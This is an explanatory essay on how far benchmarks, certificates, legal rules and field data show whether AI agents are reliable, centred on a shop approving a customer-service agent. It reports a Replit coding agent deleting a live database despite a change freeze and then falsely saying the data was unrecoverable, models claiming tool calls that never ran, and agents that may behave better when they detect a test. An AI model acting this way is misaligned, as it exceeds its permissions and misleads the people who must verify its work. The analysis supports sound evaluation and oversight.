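*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually a fake citation. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 in the database in October, including 1,492 from the United States.

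Bloomberg's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 cases in late December 2025. The database therefore grew by about five cases a day both before and after May, though some of the additions may be older decisions that came to light late.

Each entry documents harm to someone, such as a judge's wasted time, a fine or a weakened case. In the best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they took to be copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

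But the number of recorded cases is the product of three quantities: how many filings use AI, how often those filings contain invented material, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Only the middle one is an error rate. Here is an invented example in which it halves while the count more than quadruples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
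| Share with invented material | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those that a court records | 5% | 15% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 450 |

Nobody knows the first and third figures for real courts, and both are probably rising. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has become easier because judges now know to look and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker.

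The database also doesn't show which products make more errors. Among the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but comparing their error rates would require knowing how many lawyers use each.

In laboratory tests, legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates don't measure how often hallucinations reach a judge, which also depends on the lawyer. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who learned that a draft contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000.

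### A coding agent and a deleted database

False statements about an agent's own actions are harder to find in the field, because someone has to compare the agent's account with what happened. In a case that became public in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted a live database. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, it then told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

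Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company kept backups. There is therefore good evidence that the agent's account of the damage was false, although the public record consists of posts and screenshots, not the full trace.

A benchmark that checks only the final state of a database would catch the deletion but not the agent's false report about it. If Lemkin had believed the report, he could have lost his data permanently. He could test it with one click, which is how the falsehood came to light, but a shop's customer who is told "I checked the policy page" has no way to verify that the agent did. Published incidents therefore overrepresent false claims that users can easily check, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims that are harder to check.

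### Measurements on developers' own traffic

Developers hold usage records that outsiders lack. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests, includes two measurements based on ChatGPT's production traffic. In the first, models with browsing switched on answered prompts typical of that traffic, and an LLM judge with web access checked the factual claims in their answers. It found errors in about 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of those made by the older o3. In the second, a monitor checked the models' reasoning for signs of deception, such as claiming to have used a tool that never ran. It flagged 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's.

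These figures reflect the mix of requests that people send, whereas researchers chose the mix in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. A developer can also examine rare failures in a deployed system. A fault that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 would probably not appear in a test of 500 questions.

Outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose the prompts, which conversations it left out or how the judge handled borderline claims. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but without them readers have only a percentage and the company's description of it. The deception figure would also fall if the models' reasoning became less informative, even if they were no less deceptive.

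An independent auditor could draw its own sample under a confidentiality agreement, have people grade part of it, and publish the error rate for each type of request. According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI has said there is now broad agreement on giving outside auditors access to companies' systems, though he was speaking about safety in general.

### Do benchmark scores predict field results?

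A fair test of whether benchmark scores predict field results compares the two for the same version of an agent, on the same kind of task, with the same definition of failure. Few studies meet all these conditions. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) provides a research assistant with tests that each laboratory can rerun on its own papers, and sets thresholds for passing. It describes its thresholds as unvalidated and says that whether such thresholds predict behaviour in the field "remains an open question".

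OpenAI's system card allows one rough comparison between public benchmarks and realistic use. GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on the public prompt sets FActScore and LongFact, and about a third as many on prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic. The public tests ranked the two models correctly but overstated the improvement. They also understated GPT-5-thinking's error rate, which was around 1% of claims on the public prompts with browsing and 4.5% on the realistic ones. Two models from one company are far too few to show how well benchmarks predict performance in deployment in general, since even with three unrelated models, a benchmark would match the ranking in deployment by chance one time in six.

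Other benchmark results seem to conflict with observations of deployed systems because the studies measured different things. Popular Information reports that the broadcasters found sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, more than twice the average for all assistants. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash scored well above GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a document it is given. The journalists tested whether assistants correctly attributed material they had searched for themselves. A model could answer well from a supplied document but attribute its own search results badly, and the consumer app may not have run either of the benchmarked versions. This contrast is a good reason not to use grounding scores to predict citation quality, a purpose Google didn't design them for.

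The rise in invented references is also consistent with better benchmark scores, because growing use can outweigh a falling error rate, as with the court filings. To check whether the two conflict, researchers would have to count how many references each model supplied and how many were false.

The shop could run a cleaner test by sending customers to two agents at random for a month. It would then draw 1,000 failed lookups from each agent's traces and have staff compare every reply with the trace. Suppose agent A reports 95% of failed lookups honestly on a benchmark and agent B reports 85%, but the shop finds that A misreports 12% of its sampled lookups and B only 5%.

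The shop should compare the agents on each kind of request before concluding that the benchmark was wrong. If A still does better on both neutral questions and demands for a yes or no, the benchmark's result is still valid, and the overall rates differ because A's customers made more of the difficult demands. A large imbalance in requests is unlikely with random assignment and 1,000 lookups each. If B does better on every kind of request, with the same agent versions and the same definition of a false report, the benchmark has failed to predict which agent is more transparent with this shop's customers.

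## Using benchmark results to approve an agent for deployment

The shop can compare how honestly two agents treat its customers only after deploying both. Someone has to approve an agent before deployment, usually based on a public score, perhaps a certificate, and whatever the developer has published.

### What an approver has to show

An approver needs evidence for a specific claim, such as "With our tools and documents, this agent will misreport fewer than one failed lookup in 100, and we can tolerate those errors." The first step in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) is to decide whether such a claim concerns a criterion or a construct. The share of failed lookups that the agent misreports is a criterion, because the deployer can count it. "Transparency" is a construct, an abstract quality that a test can measure only indirectly.

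An approver who applies a benchmark score to the shop assumes that the tasks resemble customers' requests, that the vendor will supply the configuration it tested, and that the benchmark counts the failures that would hurt the shop. Evidence for these assumptions has to come from outside the benchmark.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must also declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance to suit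 its purpose. Neither article specifies a numerical threshold or a benchmark.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a vendor that replaces the model inside its agent will have to consider whether that counts as a significant design change. If one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the amended law requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out that use.

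An agent that answers questions about returns isn't high-risk, so Article 15 won't cover it, but Article 50 does. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the postponement doesn't affect it. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

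Transparency in Article 50 therefore mainly concerns whether a machine produced something. An agent can introduce itself as an AI, falsely claim to have checked the policy page, and still satisfy the duty to identify itself. Consumer law on misleading customers may apply to the false claim, but benchmark scores are not part of that legal test either.

### Voluntary guidance

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

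Rabanser and colleagues responded in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want evaluators to state whether a result is meant to support augmentation, where a person checks the agent's work, or automation, where nobody does. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for the first and not for the second. If the shop's staff read every draft reply, they can correct the one in ten that is wrong. If the agent answers 10,000 requests a day unsupervised, 1,000 customers get a bad answer. (The first case assumes that staff keep reading the drafts after weeks of mostly good ones.)

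In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published more detailed advice for outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). The document advises evaluators to inspect test questions by hand where possible, to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and to make tests of customer-facing systems resemble real use. But it excludes agent tests, tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. The shop needs help with all three to learn from a test how often an agent will misreport its failed lookups.

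A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, is more relevant to the shop's problem. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says the draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. It is also voluntary, and NIST accepted comments on it until October 2026.

### A commercial certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, sells insurance and certification for AI agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it launched with $15 million from investors. Its certificate, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Accredited auditors assess the vendor's controls, and AIUC tests the agent repeatedly before deciding whether to issue the certificate.

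One mandatory control directly concerns factuality. It requires the vendor to appoint outside experts to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The control's description sets no maximum hallucination rate, so a certificate may show the shop that someone tested for hallucinations but not how many they found.

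Ada, a company that sells customer-service agents, obtained the certificate in July 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) gives the version of the standard and a date, but not the model version, tools or error rate. The shop would have to ask Ada for those details.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask that because the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses which agent to certify. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, much as credit rating agencies before 2008 took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive, but its strength depends on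 how much of the damage the policies cover. For example, a customer who misses a return deadline because of an agent's false answer may never make a claim.

BSI, one of the auditors, advertises the certificate on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as helping to demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment." AIUC is more careful in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026. It distinguishes certification, which shows that an agent met specified criteria, from assurance about one configured system in its own environment. It argues that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for" the judgement of the institution that uses the agent.

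AIUC illustrates this with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. A tester tries to make it exceed its authority, and the report records the criteria, the failures, the repairs and the remaining risk. The institution then decides whether to accept that risk. Such a report would be far more useful to the shop than the certificate alone.

### What developers disclose

If the vendor has no certificate, the shop can look at what the developer publishes. Two indexes measure this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large models on 100 indicators, covering areas such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score was about 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The indicators and the companies changed between editions, so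 the drop in the average is not a reliable measure of how much transparency changed.

For the AI Agent Index (2025), seven experts recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They found public information for all but 227 of the 1,350 items, but the gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other systems. Nine of the agents came with capability benchmarks. Twenty-five had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no published third-party testing. Developers often document the language model but not the agent built on it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

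A developer may have run tests without publishing the results, and an agent with published results may still be unreliable. Suppose vendor A publishes its harness, every trace and the finding that its agent misreports 20% of failed lookups. Vendor B's agent misreports only 1%, but B publishes nothing about it. Any fair index of disclosure would rank A higher. The shop can reject A's agent because of its published error rate, but it would have to test B's agent before approving it.

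The type of document matters as well. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. With the code alone, an outsider can run the agent again but can't check what it did in the run that produced the advertised result.

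### How many clean trials are enough?

The shop therefore needs trials of its own, and the number depends on the failure rate it can accept. If an agent fails each request with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

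The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 clean trials, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent with a rate of exactly 1% would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. To support a rate below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 clean trials. Each failure raises the bound:

| Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 tasks |
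|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | about 160 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 26 |

These are upper limits, so the agent's actual failure rate may be much lower, but even a rate of 0.1% would mean ten failures a day.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 trials with no recorded failure support a true failure rate below about 1.25%, not 1%. Choosing the best of several agents also weakens the evidence. If the shop tests 20 agents on 300 trials each, and each agent fails 1% of requests, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300 by luck. The shop should test the agent it chooses on a new set of trials before relying on its result.

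Repeated runs of one task are not independent trials, because whatever makes the agent pass or fail is usually still there on the next run. Suppose an agent always fails the same 5% of customer requests and never fails the others. The shop tests it on 30 requests drawn at random, ten times each. There is a 21% chance that the sample includes none of the requests it fails, in which case all 300 runs will be clean. With 300 different requests drawn the same way, the chance of a clean result would be about two in ten million.

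A rough correction uses ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task. With *m* runs per task, *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 1, the 300 runs count as 30, and at ρ = 0.5 they count as about 55, which puts the upper bound near 5.5%. NIST, in a publication called AI 800-3, offers a fuller treatment, with statistical models that separate the difficulty of questions from other sources of variation. Repeated runs are still the right way to measure consistency, but they can't tell the shop about requests it never tried.

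### An agent with a score of 96%

Now suppose a vendor offers the shop a support agent that passed 96% of 200 tasks on a public customer-service benchmark. Auditors have repaired the benchmark, so the score is sound for what it measures. Even if it carried over perfectly to the shop, a 4% failure rate would mean 400 failed requests a day. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the score leaves several things unknown:

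| Unknown | What could go wrong | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The order system returns an empty list when it times out, and the agent tells the customer there is no such order | Run the agent on a copy of the shop's systems and make each tool fail |
| Documents | Two policy pages give different deadlines for sale items | Write questions from the shop's own pages, including the contradictory ones |
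| Users | Customers insist on a yes or no, or write in a mixture of languages | Draw test requests at random from past conversations |
| Error costs | The benchmark counts a wrong postage charge and an improper $900 refund as one failure each | Grade failures by cost and cap the refunds the agent can issue |
| Later updates | The vendor replaces the model in March | Require notice of changes and repeat the tests |

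A random sample of requests won't test the agent's transparency very well. If lookups fail in 2% of requests, a sample of 300 will contain about six failed lookups. Even if the agent reports all six honestly, its false-report rate could be as high as 39%. The shop should create several hundred varied failures on its test copy and grade the replies against the traces. Honest reports on all of 300 failures would support a false-report rate below 1%, or at most two false reports a day if 200 lookups fail daily.

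Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences. If two customers a day wrongly believe that the agent checked a deadline, the shop may have to give a few refunds. If one of them was instead asking whether a recalled heater is safe to use, the saving in staff time hardly matters. The shop could keep the agent for returns and send every safety question to a person, which would do more good than making the test result more precise.

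No local test fully reproduces real customers, so the shop should release the agent in stages. At first the agent drafts replies and staff send them. Then it answers 5% of customers on its own and encounters about ten failed lookups a day, so the shop needs about a month to observe 300. Starting with so few customers also limits the damage, because an agent that misreported one failed lookup in 20 would mislead only about one customer every two days.

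After full release, the shop has to keep checking a sample of traces. By the 3/*n* rule, it must check about 3/*p* traces to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false report when the rate is *p*. If an update raises the rate to 5%, that is 60 traces, or two days' work at 30 a day. By then the agent will have misled about 20 customers. At a rate of 1%, detection takes ten days, but the agent again misleads about 20 customers. That number depends only on the share of failed lookups that the shop checks, which is 15% here (3/0.15 = 20), so doubling the checks would halve it.

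AIUC recommends basing such checks on the agent's inputs, the content it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, and the actions that followed. It advises against treating the model's written reasoning as an authoritative record of what the agent did. It also says an institution should reassess an agent after changes such as a new model, prompt, document source or tool, wider permissions, or a different group of customers. The shop controls some of these changes, so an employee who rewrites the returns policy should tell whoever runs the tests.

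### A minimum requirement or a certificate?

The best argument for requiring a benchmark score is that the shop can learn more from a bad result than from a good one. An agent that misreports 30% of simple simulated failures would be acceptable only if it reported real failures far more accurately, and there is seldom reason to expect that. A minimum score lets the shop cheaply narrow 20 vendors to three, using the same test for all of them. It also gives vendors a reason to fix faults before they reach customers.

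A minimum benchmark score can exclude good agents if the answer key is wrong, and it excludes no agents once they all pass. The shop should let a vendor contest a result by providing the agent's traces, and should drop a benchmark that no longer separates good agents from bad ones.

A score must meet a much higher standard to serve as a certificate, since an approver would have to treat a pass as enough. The economic case for certification is reasonable. Checking 3,000 traces at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which a small shop can't spare, and a trusted tester could do the work once for hundreds of buyers. But shops that use the same agent have different tools, policies and customers, and many of the failures would come from these differences. A flaw in a shared test would also mislead all the buyers at once. AIUC, which profits from certification, warns that dependence on a few testers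 or methods could create "correlated false confidence."

Certification can work under stricter conditions, as it does in aviation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. An equivalent certificate for an agent would specify the agent's configuration, the kinds of request it covers, and what counts as a failure. It would also give the number of independent trials and failures, and expire when the agent changed. A single benchmark percentage gives the shop almost none of this information, so it is good grounds for rejecting an agent but not for approving one.

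### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The shop's safety case might claim that the agent misreports fewer than 1% of failed lookups as long as it runs on the current model, handles only returns, and can refund no more than $50. Three hundred simulated failures with no misreports would support that claim if the simulated failures resemble real ones, the graders catch false reports, and the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. A reviewer can then challenge each assumption and identify what the shop still needs to check, such as whether the graders are accurate.

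*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that safety cases should state and justify such assumptions openly. It also argues that tests can give a safety case only limited support, because they can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit only on how often an agent fails on requests like those in the sample. It doesn't cover what the agent could do with a new tool, or when someone finds a way to manipulate it.

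Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for safety case reviews before the company releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. These reviews are not independent, because the company that judges the safety case also sells the model.

A developer that tests one version after another until one passes faces the same statistical problem as a shop that tests 20 agents and keeps the winner. The problem is worse if the developer uses the failed tests to guide training, because the next version may learn to pass those tests without improving elsewhere. An approver should therefore ask whether the version on sale has passed tests that the developer didn't use to fix it.
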